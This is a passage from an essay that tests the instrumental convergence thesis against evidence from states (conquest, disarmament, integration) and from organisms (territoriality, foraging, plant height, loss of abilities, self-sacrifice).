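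These failures are a problem for Waltz's theory, but they partly support Mearsheimer's. Schweller noted that a state doesn't benefit from conquest if its neighbours reliably unite to undo its gains. If they unite late or not at all, a state that wants security has more reason to expand. However, one successful conqueror is enough to bring a region under an empire, so the number of empires doesn't show how many states wanted one.

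### Which states disappeared

Fazal points out in *State Death* that half the countries on a world map of 1816 no longer exist, but that few states have disappeared since 1945. State death usually means the formal loss of control over foreign policy, which is how Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012) define it in *When States Die*. By that standard Korea died in 1905, when Japan took over its foreign relations, five years before annexing it. According to Asian Review of Books' *Before Colonization*, Korea and Cambodia became states again after colonial rule, while Dagestan lasted only from 1834 to 1859.

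States did not always disappear through conquest. Christopher's *State Failure in the Twentieth Century* reports that some joined their neighbours for ideological reasons, while others became part of colonial empires. Most violent state deaths came before 1945.

A state's location seems to affect its survival more than its power does. Fazal found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially likely to die. Each rival might prefer the buffer to stay independent but fear that the other will take it first, a commitment problem of the kind Fearon described. Poland's neighbours divided it several times, and the Soviet Union annexed Estonia in 1940. Fazal found only a weak relationship between a state's power and its survival. This counts against the argument that a state should seek power to be safe, although stronger states may have had more dangerous enemies.

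Since 1945 even very weak states have been fairly safe from conquest. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has remained independent, partly because it could rely on a regional defence treaty. A government that wants to survive therefore need not seek military power, since it can sometimes rely on the power of other states.

### Smaller conquests since 1945

Fazal attributes much of the decline to a norm against conquest, which the United States promoted. The United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force against another state's territory or independence. If that explanation is right, governments now see conquest as illegitimate or expect other governments to punish it.

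*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman, 2020) used more complete data to argue that conquest changed more than it declined. Attempts to take whole countries became much rarer, but states kept seizing small pieces of land. Before 1945 states often started a war and then occupied a large territory, whereas they now more often seize a small area and try to avoid a war. They increasingly choose places with few people and no garrison, where the other side may decide the land is not worth fighting for.

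Seizing even a small piece of territory is still a gamble. In 1999 Pakistani troops occupied mountain posts in Kashmir that Indian soldiers had left for the winter. India fought for about two months and recovered most of the posts. Altman concludes that states now avoid aggression likely to start a war, rather than all attempts to take territory. On this view, they hold back mainly because of the losses they expect, and might attempt larger conquests if they expected to lose less.

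Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the material or ethnic value of land largely fails to explain why states try to seize small pieces of it. They trace many of the attempts to officers who want to advance their careers and to be seen taking territory. *Patterns of Inadvertent Expansion, 1816–2014* finds that great powers surprisingly often gained territory inadvertently, through expansion that did not start with a decision by the national government. In 1818, for example, the American general Andrew Jackson captured Spanish posts in Florida without clear authority, and his government then used the capture to press Spain to sell Florida. In such cases, a state's growth is weak evidence that anyone was pursuing power to help the state survive.

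States have also found ways to control others without annexing them. Fazal's *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths, although the United States wanted to replace their governments and left their borders alone. The practice is older than the norm of 1945. Goettlich's *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves* (2025) examines nineteenth-century empires that refrained from conquest but still practised imperialism. Britain, for instance, forced China to open ports to its trade but did not try to govern the whole country. So conquest may have declined partly because states can get the same benefits with less effort.

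### Ukraine and the return of large claims

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 with hardly any fighting. Crimea had about two million people and several Ukrainian bases, whereas the territory that states seize now is usually empty borderland. In February 2022 Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine and sent troops towards Kyiv. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) calls the invasion an outlier because Russia tried to capture an entire sovereign country. Ukraine resisted with weapons from other countries and prevented this. In September 2022 Russia declared that it had annexed four more regions, although it did not fully control them. By the end of 2025 it held about a fifth of Ukraine.

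Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows that a state may still try to conquer a whole country, but it was not the first such attempt since 1945. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out the next year. RealClearWorld warns that other powers may be more tempted to start wars of conquest if Russia keeps Ukrainian land, especially if other governments recognise the transfer. The National Interest's *Territorial Sovereignty* notes that there is some precedent for such recognition, since the United States has recognised Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights.

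Russia's motives are harder to establish. President Vladimir Putin said that NATO's expansion threatened Russia, which would make the invasion of Ukraine a means to security. But he had also written in 2021 that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and a ruler who believes this may want Ukraine for its own sake. The invasion led Finland to join NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, after both had stayed out of military alliances for decades. Defensive realists would expect this kind of result when a state invades another for security.

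Small seizures remain the more typical form of conquest, as Dan Altman's new book, *Taking Territory*, argues at greater length (introduced in Dickey Center, *Dan Altman*, 2026). The war in Ukraine is a reason to doubt that the restraint on larger conquests is permanent, but one war can't show that such conquests are becoming common again.

### Power that governments gave up

South Africa had built six nuclear weapons by 1989. President F. W. de Klerk then ordered the government to dismantle them, which he announced publicly in 1993. He said the threat to the country had receded because Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. The weapons had little use against opponents inside South Africa, and giving them up helped end the country's isolation, so the government seems to have judged them useless and harmful to keep. Some critics suspect that it also did not want a future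 black-majority government to inherit them, which would make the decision partly an attempt to limit someone else's power.

De Klerk could not know who might threaten South Africa in twenty years, which by Mearsheimer's reasoning was a reason to keep the bombs. South Africa was not a great power, so its decision does not refute Mearsheimer's theory. But the instrumental convergence thesis is not limited to great powers, and South Africa's government gave up an unusually powerful means of defence when the expected benefits of keeping it fell.

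Czechoslovakia's division had more to do with conflicting aims. The Czech prime minister, Václav Klaus, wanted rapid market reforms and an effective central government. His Slovak counterpart, Vladimír Mečiar, wanted slower reforms and much more independence for Slovakia. Neither could get what he wanted in a shared state. They gave up a country of more than 15 million people, but each gained fuller control over a smaller one. Polls suggested that most citizens opposed the split, and the politicians did not hold a referendum. The split is therefore good evidence that leaders may prefer autonomy to a larger state, but not that these leaders had lost interest in power.

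European integration began when six governments each gave up some freedom at home in return for influence over the others. In 1951 France, West Germany and four other countries agreed to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. France gained some say over industries that Germany would need for another war, and West Germany gained a way out of the controls the Allies had imposed on it.

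Germany gave up more power when it adopted the euro in 1999. Its central bank had effectively set interest rates for neighbours that tied their currencies to the German mark, and the euro gave those neighbours a vote. Chancellor Helmut Kohl thought closer union would help other countries trust a reunited Germany, and German exporters benefited from stable exchange rates. Kohl saw some use in monetary power, but keeping it would have interfered with other things he wanted.

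Rosato's more realist explanation in *Europe's Troubles* (2011) is that western European states integrated mainly because they were too weak to balance the Soviet Union separately. This may explain the early decades, but it fits the euro less well, which came after the Soviet Union collapsed. Members kept their armies, their vetoes over most foreign policy and the right to leave, which Britain used in 2020. They have been much more willing to share authority over trade than over defence.

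### When restraint looks like failure

Suppose two governments could each attack a neighbour to seize a province. One values the province at 10 and the other at nothing, and a war would do either of them 3 worth of damage. If the chance of winning is 20 percent, the first government can expect 2 − 3 = −1 from attacking, so neither attacks and an observer can't tell which one wants the province. If the chance rises to 60 percent, the first can expect 6 − 3 = 3, so it attacks and the second doesn't.

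Many famous limits on expansion are weak evidence that a state wanted no more power. Napoleon's armies stopped because his enemies defeated them, and Russia withdrew from around Kyiv after its attack failed. Peaceful borders are also ambiguous evidence, because a government may have considered an attack and decided against it without telling anyone.

The evidence that states seek to survive is much stronger than the evidence that they seek unlimited expansion. Nearly every government maintains armed forces or relies on someone else's protection, and voluntary mergers are rare. Leaders with very different aims behave this way, which supports the claim that states pursue survival whatever their other aims, although leaders also have a personal interest in preserving the state they govern. Some states have expanded until others stopped them, but many have accepted smaller territories, fewer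 weapons or shared authority when these served their other aims.

The United States is probably the most informative case. It invaded Canada in 1812 and failed, and it took about half of Mexico's territory in 1848. During the twentieth century it became strong enough to conquer Canada, but it never tried. Americans could trade with Canada and cooperate on defence without governing a resentful population. Meanwhile, their government acquired allies and military bases across the world, so it apparently had enough neighbouring land but still wanted more power. Its restraint over land may also depend on who is in office. In January 2025 Donald Trump called for Canada to become an American state, and he refused to rule out military force to gain control of Greenland or the Panama Canal.

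## How organisms compete for food, space and light

Trees, birds and worms all take resources from rivals without needing to work out what is useful. An oak tree can't give reasons for what it takes, unlike a leader who explains, truthfully or not, why a country needs more land.

### Behaving as if to reproduce

Organisms generally behave as if they were trying to leave as many surviving descendants as possible. The young of close relatives count too, so self-sacrifice can be worthwhile. Organisms behave this way because they inherited their bodies and habits from ancestors that reproduced, and they don't need to have reproduction as a goal. A reed warbler, for example, feeds whatever begs in its nest. This is usually its own chick, but sometimes it is a young cuckoo that has pushed the warbler's eggs out. The warbler keeps feeding the cuckoo, although a bird that wanted descendants and understood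 the situation would stop.

Hunger is a built-in motive in warblers, as it is in people, so a warbler does not eat as a means to having descendants. Selection also favours the same result, more descendants, in every species, so a habit that many species share is only weak evidence for Bostrom's thesis, which concerns agents with different final goals. Differences between species are more informative, because if some do best by taking more of a resource and others by taking less, the usefulness of taking more depends on circumstances even when the end is the same.

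### When a territory is worth defending

A territory is an area from which an animal keeps others out. Brown (1964) argued in *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems* that selection produces territorial behaviour only when something an animal needs is scarce and exclusive use of it is worth more than the time, energy and risk of injury that defence takes.

Brandt's cormorants, on the Pacific coast of North America, feed at sea, where no bird could keep others away from the fish. They defend only the nest and a few feet of rock around it, and Brown thought they would do the same however scarce fish became. A male sage grouse could drive others away from a patch of food, but food is plentiful in the breeding season, so he would gain nothing, and he might draw predators to the chicks. Males instead compete for mates by fighting on shared display grounds, sometimes drawing blood.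 In one study Brown cites, the dominant males had 74 percent of the matings.

Frank Gill and Larry Wolf measured both sides of this trade-off in Kenya's golden-winged sunbirds, which feed on nectar and chase other birds away from their flowers. The blog post *The Cheapest Way To Go* (2013) summarises their 1975 study as finding that a bird uses less energy per day defending good flowers than feeding peacefully at poor ones. According to the biologists John Krebs and Nicholas Davies in their textbook *An Introduction to Behavioural Ecology*, a sunbird uses about 400 calories an hour perching, 1,000 feeding and 2,000 chasing intruders. (These are small calories, each a thousandth of a food-label calorie.) It can meet its daily needs in 4 hours of feeding if each flower holds 2 microlitres of nectar, and in 2.7 hours if each holds 3.

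Suppose keeping others out raises the nectar from 2 microlitres to 3. The owner then feeds for 1.3 hours less a day and sits instead, which saves 1.3 × 600 = 780 calories. Owners spent about 0.28 hours a day on defence, which uses 0.28 × 1,600 = 448 calories more than sitting. Holding a territory therefore saves the bird 332 calories a day.

The same figures imply that defence is not worthwhile when flowers are rich in nectar. If flowers already hold 3 microlitres and defence would raise this to 4, feeding time falls only from 2.7 hours to 2. That saves about 400 calories, less than the 448 that defence uses, so the bird would do better to leave the flowers undefended.

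Brown also described a case in which a bird can benefit from holding more space than it needs for food. If only birds with a territory can breed, an aggressive bird leaves more offspring than those it shuts out, even when there is enough food for all. Selection depends on how many offspring an animal leaves compared with others, so it can favour harming rivals as well as having more offspring. Someone whose final goal is to cure a disease has no such reason to keep other people out of the laboratory.

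Restraint in competition can evolve only if it benefits the animal that shows it, or at least its relatives. The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed in 1962 that territories had evolved to keep populations from growing too large. Brown objected that a gene becomes more common only if its carriers do better than other members of the population. If everyone benefits equally from restraint, including animals that show none, the genes for restraint do not spread.

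### Hawks and doves

John Maynard Smith and George Price showed how it can do so in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973). The best-known version of their argument is the hawk-dove game, in which two animals of the same species compete for a prize. A "hawk" fights until it wins or is injured. A "dove" makes threats but retreats if the other attacks. Suppose the prize is worth 4 points, an injury subtracts 10, and when two doves meet, each is equally likely to get the prize.

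| Average result for | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A hawk | −3 | 4 |
| A dove | 0 | 2 |

The −3 is the average result of an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10. In a population of doves, everyone earns 2, but a single hawk would earn 4 and leave more offspring, so hawks would spread. In a population of hawks, everyone loses 3 on average, and a dove would do better by earning nothing. If a share p of the population are hawks, a hawk earns −3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 7p on average, and a dove earns 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p. These are equal when 40 percent of the animals are hawks (p = 0.4), and both kinds then earn 1.2. If hawks become more common than this, doves do better, and the share of hawks falls again.

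Fighting therefore helps an animal among doves and harms one among hawks, so its value depends on what the others do. The size of the prize matters too. If the prize were worth 12, a hawk would earn 1 on average against another hawk, while a dove would still get nothing against a hawk. Every animal would end up fighting and earning 1 on average, although each would earn 6 if they were all doves. Male elephant seals are close to this situation, because a few bulls father most of the pups on a beach and a male that never challenges another will probably father none.

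Animals can avoid most fights by following a convention. Suppose that each one fights if it was there first and retreats if it came second, and that each is equally often in either position. They then earn 2 on average, and none get hurt. A hawk that joined this population would earn only 0.5, because owners fight back. A dove would earn 1, so neither would spread. The convention depends on injuries being serious, though an observer might conclude that these animals respect property. If an injury subtracted only 2, a hawk would earn 2.5 and the convention would break down.

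### Leaving food behind

Even an animal with no rivals nearby eventually has to leave one feeding place and look for another. In *Optimal Foraging, the Marginal Value Theorem* (1976), Eric Charnov considered an animal that feeds in patches, such as a bee moving between flower heads. The animal gets food more slowly as it depletes a patch. Charnov showed that it gets the most food per hour if it leaves when its feeding rate in the patch falls to its average for the whole trip, including travel time.

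Suppose that after t minutes in a patch an animal has eaten t/(t + 1) of the food there, and that the next patch is T minutes away. Its food per minute, including travel, is t/(t + 1) divided by t + T. This is highest when t² = T, which we find by setting the derivative to zero. If the next patch is 4 minutes away, the animal should leave after 2 minutes.

| Minutes in the patch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
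| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the food eaten | 50% | 67% | 75% | 80% | 89% |
| Patches' worth of food per minute, including 4 minutes' travel | 0.100 | 0.111 | 0.107 | 0.100 | 0.074 |

After 2 minutes the patch yields 1/(t + 1)², or one-ninth, of its original food per minute, which equals the average for the trip. If the next patch were only 1 minute away, the animal should leave after 1 minute, with half the food uneaten. If it were 9 minutes away, the animal should stay for 3 minutes.

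Alex Kacelnik tested the marginal value theorem in 1984 with wild starlings, which he trained to collect mealworms for their chicks from a feeder that made them wait longer for each successive worm. They took more worms per visit when the feeder was farther from the nest, roughly as the theorem predicts. But in a 2001 review, Peter Nonacs found that animals tend to stay in food patches longer than the theorem predicts. He suggested that it leaves out predators, hunger and other things that matter to them.

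In Charnov's model, an animal never has enough food. It may leave a third of the food in a patch because it can get more elsewhere, so leaving food behind doesn't show that it is satiated. To recognise satiation, we would have to see what the animal does when no better patch is available.

### Animals with time to spare

Some animals stop feeding because they have enough. Thomas Schoener distinguished two kinds of feeder in *Theory of Feeding Strategies* (1971). An energy maximiser leaves more offspring the more it eats, like a female fish that lays more eggs as she grows. A time minimiser needs a certain amount of food and benefits from getting it quickly. Gill and Wolf's *Comparative Foraging Efficiencies of Some Montane Sunbirds in Kenya* (1978) attributes this benefit to the time left for other activities.

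An energy maximiser and a time minimiser are hard to tell apart while they are feeding, because both do best by eating fast. They behave differently when food becomes easier to find. If catching each insect takes half as long, an energy maximiser hunts for as long as before and eats twice as much, whereas a time minimiser eats the same amount and stops in half the time. The Swedish lottery winners, who worked slightly less after a windfall, were in between.

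Herbers (1981) noted in *Time resources and laziness in animals* that many animals spend a surprising share of their active hours doing nothing. She explained this with a simple thermostat-like rule, in which an animal starts looking for food when it feels hungry and stops when it is full. In her model, an animal that follows this rule often spends less than half its time looking for food, and it does not have to calculate anything.

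Sims (1993), in *Life in the Slow Lane*, gives rough figures for how active wild animals are. Most are inactive about two-thirds of the time. Even shrews, despite their reputation for constant hunger, rest 68 percent of the time and look for food about a fifth of the time. Lions are active less than a quarter of the time, moose about 48 percent and migrating caribou about 80 percent. Herbers suggests that grazing and browsing animals may have to eat huge quantities to get enough of nutrients such as sodium.

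An animal might also rest because it has failed to find food and is saving energy. In *When carnivores are "full and lazy"*, Jeschke (2007) checked this by comparing how much 16 species of birds and mammals kill with how much they need. On average they reached satiation 88 percent of the time. This favours Herbers's explanation, at least for carnivores.

The biologist Paul Sherman told Sims that animals are never really idle from an evolutionary point of view, since rest should also help them reproduce. A resting lion digests its meal, keeps cool and may be near a waterhole where prey will come. Herbers replied that some of these animals would rather lie in the shade than work. Another kill would not be worth the effort under either explanation, and both could be right, because the lion can enjoy a rest that is also good for it.

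Much of this satiation occurs because an animal can eat only as much as its stomach holds. A lion can't save half a zebra for next month, because the meat would rot or hyenas would take it. Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird, can store its food, and buries tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn. People can store money for longer than the bird can store seeds, so a lion's idleness is a poor guide to how much people would want.

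### Why trees are tall

A plant in the open can catch plenty of light close to the ground. A trunk is useful mainly because it lifts a tree's leaves above those of its neighbours, and the tree has to build and maintain the wood. Falster and Westoby (2003), in *Plant height and evolutionary games*, treat height as a game because the benefit of being tall depends on how tall the other plants are.

Suppose two plants share 10 units of light. If they are equally tall, each gets 5. If one is taller, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Growing a trunk uses up 2 units.

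| Result for a plant that | If its neighbour stays short | If its neighbour grows tall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays short | 5 | 2 |
| Grows tall | 8 − 2 = 6 | 5 − 2 = 3 |

Growing tall is better whatever the neighbour does, so selection will favour it. Both plants then get 5 units of light, the same as if both had stayed short, but each has used 2 units to grow wood. Selection stops favouring more height when the extra trunk would use more than the extra light provides. If a second length of trunk took 4 units to grow, a plant that overtopped its tall neighbour would be left with 8 − 6 = 2 units, less than the 3 it already has.

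Falster and Westoby conclude that the height of the world's vegetation is inefficient for growth and results from an arms race. *Competitive games among plants*, from the University of Texas at Austin, says the same can happen underground, where a plant that grows more fine roots takes water and nutrients from its neighbours. Real plants fit the theory fairly well. For example, Thomas Givnish reported in 1982 that forest herbs tend to be taller where plant cover is denser.

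Tall trunks are an example of convergence by selection, since tree ferns, palms and oaks evolved them separately. The competition for height resembles the sales ranking and the security dilemma, because each competitor's effort only cancels out the others'. Unlike governments, which can negotiate limits on weapons, trees have no way to limit this competition by agreement. A plant with no neighbours gains little from a trunk, so forests are good evidence that rivals drive one another to take more but give little support to Bostrom's further claim that an agent without rivals would also keep accumulating resources.

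### Abilities that organisms lose

Flight helps a bird escape, find food and reach new places. Yet Wright, Steadman and Witt (2016), in *Predictable evolution toward flightlessness in volant island birds*, count more than 1,000 separate lineages of island birds that have lost it.

They also looked for smaller changes in birds that still fly. Among more than 8,000 dead birds from 868 species, those from species living only on islands had smaller flight muscles for their weight than their continental relatives. They then measured skeletons from 366 populations on 80 islands in the Pacific and the Caribbean. On islands with fewer kinds of birds of prey and no native mammals that hunt birds, the birds had longer legs and smaller breastbones, to which the flight muscles attach. The number of predator species predicted these changes better than the size of the island did. This suggests that large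 flight muscles are mainly worth the energy they use when birds face predators.

The trend is usually slight. Wright told National Geographic, in *On islands even flying birds are edging towards flightlessness*, that none of the species she studied was close to flightless. But birds can lose flight entirely, and fairly quickly. *Rapid loss of flight in the Aldabra white-throated rail* estimates that the rail on the Indian Ocean island of Aldabra lost flight in less than 130,000 years. Disuse does not always shrink an ability, however. Indian Runner ducks hardly fly, and people probably domesticated them more than 1,000 years ago, but *A transition toward flightlessness in Mallards, Indian Runner Ducks* reports that they have kept roughly the same flight muscles as wild mallards.

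Parasites can lose much more because their hosts do much for them. A tapeworm has no mouth or gut and absorbs food that its host has already digested. The barnacle *Sacculina* begins life as a swimming larva with legs and an eye. Once inside a crab, it loses both and grows into a mass of threads that draw food from the crab's body. Myxozoans, microscopic parasites that mostly infect fish and worms, are related to jellyfish but have no nerves.

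These losses show that an ability can stop being worth maintaining, though a planner might have kept it anyway. The dodo's ancestors flew to Mauritius, where no mammals hunted them, and their descendants lost the ability to fly. Sailors arrived in 1598 with rats, pigs and other animals, and the dodo was extinct within about a century. Unlike a person who keeps a fire extinguisher for decades without using it, selection can't preserve an ability just because it might be useful in ten thousand years.

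### What a brain is worth

Bostrom uses the sea squirt as an example of an organism that gives up cognition. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its brain, which it needs less now that it no longer moves.

After its larva settles, the sea squirt replaces a small brain suited to swimming with a larger one suited to sitting still. *Proteome analysis refines molecular processes underlying metamorphosis in the ascidian Ciona intestinalis* (Capitanio, Mercurio and colleagues, 2026) describes a larva with fewer than 100 neurons in its central nervous system. Most of these disappear after it settles, but other larval cells turn into neurons and help build a new nervous system. *Sea squirt myths busted* (2008), a post on the blog NeuroDojo, quotes two specialists who say that the adult's brain is about ten times as large as the larva's.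 According to *Transcription Factors of the bHLH Family Delineate Vertebrate Landmarks*, adults have lost the larva's light-sensing cells but still respond to light, for instance by closing their siphons.

Bostrom argues that an agent may prefer less intelligence when more of it would take too much time, effort or storage. Several animals illustrate this tradeoff. Myxozoans have lost their nervous systems, and Mexican cavefish have lost their eyes. Damian Moran and colleagues estimated in 2015 that eyes and the brain tissue that serves them would take about 15 percent of the resting energy of a one-gram fish. In a 2013 study, Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for larger or smaller brains. Females with larger brains were better at telling numbers apart, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer offspring. The human brain makes up about 2 percent of body weight and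 uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest.

However, safety from predators does not always favour smaller brains. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* (Sayol, Downing and colleagues, 2018) compared more than 1,900 bird species and found that island birds tend to evolve larger brains than their mainland relatives, possibly because birds that can't easily leave a small island have to find new ways to feed themselves in bad years. Moving to an island can therefore make cognition more useful even when it reduces the need for flight.

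Cognitive improvement is a convergent means only where an agent gains more from better decisions than it gives up to make them. A guppy grows a larger brain with energy it could have put into eggs, so it gains only if the brain helps it reproduce in the pond where it lives. A person who learns to read gives up some hours and can use the skill for the rest of her life, including for goals she does not have yet. Her case cannot be used to judge whether a tapeworm would benefit from a larger brain, nor can the tapeworm's be used to judge the value of extra intelligence to agents that can acquire it easily and use it for many purposes.

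## Self-sacrifice as a test of whether self-preservation is universal

Honeybees die defending their nests, salmon die after spawning, and people die for their countries. These deaths seem to be exceptions to self-preservation, which looks like the safest item on Bostrom's list because a dead agent can do nothing more for its goals. An animal that fights over food also risks its life, but usually for something it will live to use. In the cases below, the death itself, or an act that nearly always causes it, produces the benefit.

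### Hamilton's rule

A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread even if the animal has fewer young as a result, because the relatives are likely to carry copies of the same gene. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out how much help is enough. The gene spreads when

r × b > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the relative has, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness is roughly the chance that the relative has inherited a copy of any particular gene of the helper's from a shared ancestor. For full siblings it is one half.

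Suppose an animal gives up two offspring of its own so that a full sibling can raise five more. Then r × b is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, which is more than the 2 offspring given up, so the gene spreads. Counting copies of the gene gives the same answer. Each of the animal's own offspring has a one in two chance of carrying the gene, so giving up two loses one copy on average. Each niece or nephew has a one in four chance, so five more add 1.25 copies on average. If the sibling could raise only three more, the gene would become rarer.

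| Relative | Relatedness | Extra offspring needed to make up for losing two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical twin | 1 | More than 2 |
| Full sibling | 1/2 | More than 4 |
| Half-sibling | 1/4 | More than 8 |
| First cousin | 1/8 | More than 16 |

Hamilton (1963), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior*, observed that an animal acting to spread its genes would give its life to save more than two brothers, but not fewer. An organism's inclusive fitness is its total effect on the spread of its genes, including the copies its relatives carry. An old or sterile animal has few or no future offspring to lose, so dying can raise its inclusive fitness even if its relatives benefit only a little.

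Biologists disagree about how general the rule is. Hamilton assumed that the effects of helping add up, which often isn't true. If it takes two defenders to drive off a predator, one defender's sacrifice is useless without the other's. Later biologists redefined b and c as statistical averages over the whole population, which makes the rule hold in every case. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, agrees with critics that this version is close to a tautology and can't predict much. He compares it to saying that a candidate wins the American presidency if and only if she gets more than 269 electoral votes. But he thinks it is still useful for classifying explanations. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, shows that there are many such rules, all of them always true, and argues that only one suited to how helping works in a given species is meaningful.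 Both sides accept that selection acts through relatives, so they disagree more about how to calculate its effects than about whether self-sacrifice can evolve this way.

### Insects that die defending their nests

When a honeybee worker stings a mammal, the barbs on her sting catch in its skin. As she pulls away, she leaves the sting and part of her abdomen behind, and she soon dies. The detached sting may keep pulsating long afterwards. According to *Appetite for self-destruction*, a study of stingless bees that defend their nests by suicidal biting, losing the sting delivers more venom and releases a scent that alarms other bees. The worker gives up little by dying, because workers rarely have offspring. The nest she defends contains the queen, the young and the colony's food.

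The honeybee queen has many more offspring to lose than a worker, and she can use her smoother sting repeatedly against rival queens. Bumblebee workers also survive stinging. *Envenomation Leads to Venom Protein Reduction and a Recovery Period* explains that they lack the honeybee's adaptation for losing the sting. So even among bees that live in colonies, selection has not always favoured stings that kill the bee using them.

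The termite *Neocapritermes taracua*, from French Guiana, has a more elaborate method. Šobotník, Bourguignon and colleagues (2012) found that its workers carry copper-containing crystals in pouches on their backs. During a fight with other termites, a worker's body can burst, mixing the crystals with fluid from its salivary glands to make a poison. The research summary *Attack of the Exploding Termites* reports that the researchers confirmed the crystals' role by moving them between workers. Removing the crystals made a worker's fluid much less toxic, and adding them to fluid from workers without crystals made it more toxic.

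Older termite workers carry more crystals and burst more readily. The researchers judged age by the mandibles, which wear down as a termite chews wood, making it worse at collecting food. Live Science's *Exploding Blue Termites Spew Toxic Goo in Battle* quotes one of them, Yves Roisin, as saying that old termites are probably less efficient and so more likely to sacrifice themselves. We would expect this from Hamilton's rule if a worker spreads its genes mainly by working for its relatives, because an old termite has less work left to give up.

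*Colobopsis explodens sp. n.* describes Southeast Asian ants that also burst during fights over territory, releasing a sticky, irritating liquid. Ants and termites evolved colonies separately, so selection converged on self-destruction here instead of self-preservation.

### Ant pupae that signal for their own destruction

Sick animals often hide their illness to avoid attack or exclusion. Dawson, Hoenigsberger and colleagues (2025), in *Altruistic disease signalling in ant colonies*, report that some ant pupae signal theirs instead. Workers of the garden ant *Lasius neglectus* normally look after pupae, but if a pupa has a deadly fungal infection, they pull it out of its cocoon, bite it and disinfect it, which destroys it before the fungus can spread. Workers recognise these pupae by chemicals on their surface. The researchers wanted to know whether the pupae produced these chemicals as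 a signal or merely as a side effect of illness.

The researchers exposed some pupae to the fungus and others to a harmless liquid, waited three days, and then kept each pupa either alone or with two workers. Ants rub their own chemicals onto one another, so the researchers had fed these workers for three weeks with sugar made with a heavier form of carbon. This let them subtract the chemicals the workers had added to a pupa's surface.

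Among 323 worker pupae, two chemicals increased only in infected pupae that were with workers. If this increase were only a side effect of illness, it should also have appeared in infected pupae that were alone. Infection raised the activity of three immune genes by about the same amount whether or not workers were there, so the immune response alone can't explain the difference.

To test whether the chemicals alone could trigger the attack, the researchers coated healthy pupae with extracts from signalling or non-signalling pupae. Workers opened more of the cocoons treated with extract from signalling pupae. The difference was barely statistically significant for worker pupae (one-sided p = 0.0496) and clearer for queen pupae (p = 0.0145).

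The 103 queen pupae in the main experiment did not signal, although they received about ten times as much fungus as the worker pupae. Their infections grew and then shrank almost threefold, while those of the worker pupae kept growing. Dawson and colleagues conclude that a pupa signals only when it can't overcome the infection on its own. That would make sense, since a queen pupa that recovers may have many offspring and a worker pupa will have none. However, the amount of fungus in a worker pupa did not predict how strongly it signalled, and nobody has tested queen pupae with an infection they can't control.

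### Cells that die for other cells

The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives in soil as single cells that eat bacteria. When food runs out, thousands of cells gather into one body. About a fifth of them form a stalk and die, and the rest become spores at the top, where an insect can carry them to new food.

If all the cells are genetically identical, r is 1, and the stalk is worthwhile whenever the spores gain more than the stalk cells lose. In mixed groups, one strain may form more than its share of the spores while the other supplies most of the cells that die in the stalk. Joan Strassmann and colleagues showed in 2000 that this can happen. But Owen Gilbert and colleagues reported in 2007 that the cells in wild groups are usually so closely related that strains which ruin the cooperation should not spread.

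The cells in an animal's body are nearly identical genetically, but only eggs and sperm pass genes to offspring. In programmed cell death, a cell produces enzymes that break it down, and other cells consume the remains. Human hands are paddle-shaped at first, and the fingers separate partly because the cells between them die. In the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, 131 of the 1,090 body cells that form during development die this way. Infected cells can also alert immune cells, which then kill them. Dawson and colleagues compare this to the signalling of the ant pupae.

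In cancer, a mutation that disables programmed cell death can help a cell's descendants multiply faster than neighbouring cells. Selection among cells then favours survival for a time, but this harms the body the cells depend on, and they usually die with it.

### Dying for one's own offspring

Male Australian redback spiders die for their own offspring rather than for other relatives. A few seconds after mating begins, the male somersaults, placing his abdomen over the female's mouthparts, and in about 65 percent of matings she starts to eat him. In *Sexual selection for male sacrifice in the Australian redback spider*, Andrade (1996) found that males who were eaten copulated for longer and fertilised more eggs than those who survived. Females that had eaten their first mate were also more likely to reject the next male. This second advantage is less certain, because Boisseau, Wilder and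 Barry (2016) found no such effect in *Sexual and nonsexual cannibalism have different effects on offspring performance*.

The male also has little to lose. Andrade (2003), in *Risky mate search and male self-sacrifice in redback spiders*, found that more than 80 percent of males die without ever finding a potential mate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a male fathers 90 spiderlings if his mate eats him and 50 if he survives. If a survivor has a one in five chance of finding another female and fathering 50 more, he can expect 60 in total, so he would father more by being eaten. Surviving would be better only if that chance were above four in five. Males do seem to respond to circumstances. Yong (2016), in *How Male Widow Spiders Avoid Being Cannibalized During Sex*, reports that male widow spiders, the group that includes redbacks, almost never offer themselves to immature females.

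Other organisms put so much into breeding once that they die afterwards. Pacific salmon stop eating on their way upriver, spawn and die within weeks. Many agaves grow for decades, flower once and die. Eric Charnov and William Schaffer showed in 1973 when natural selection favours this. Suppose 1 percent of a plant's seeds survive to flower the next year, and a plant that holds something back has a 50 percent chance of surviving to flower again. That chance of survival is worth as much as 50 seeds, so selection favours dying after flowering only if it produces more than 50 extra seeds. This threshold rises with adult survival and falls with seedling survival.

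Exhaustion alone does not explain all of these deaths. A female octopus typically stops eating while she guards her eggs, and dies around the time they hatch. In 1977 Jerome Wodinsky removed a pair of glands from females of one species after they had laid. They left their eggs, began to eat again and lived much longer. The females were therefore able to survive after laying, but their hormones normally prevent it.

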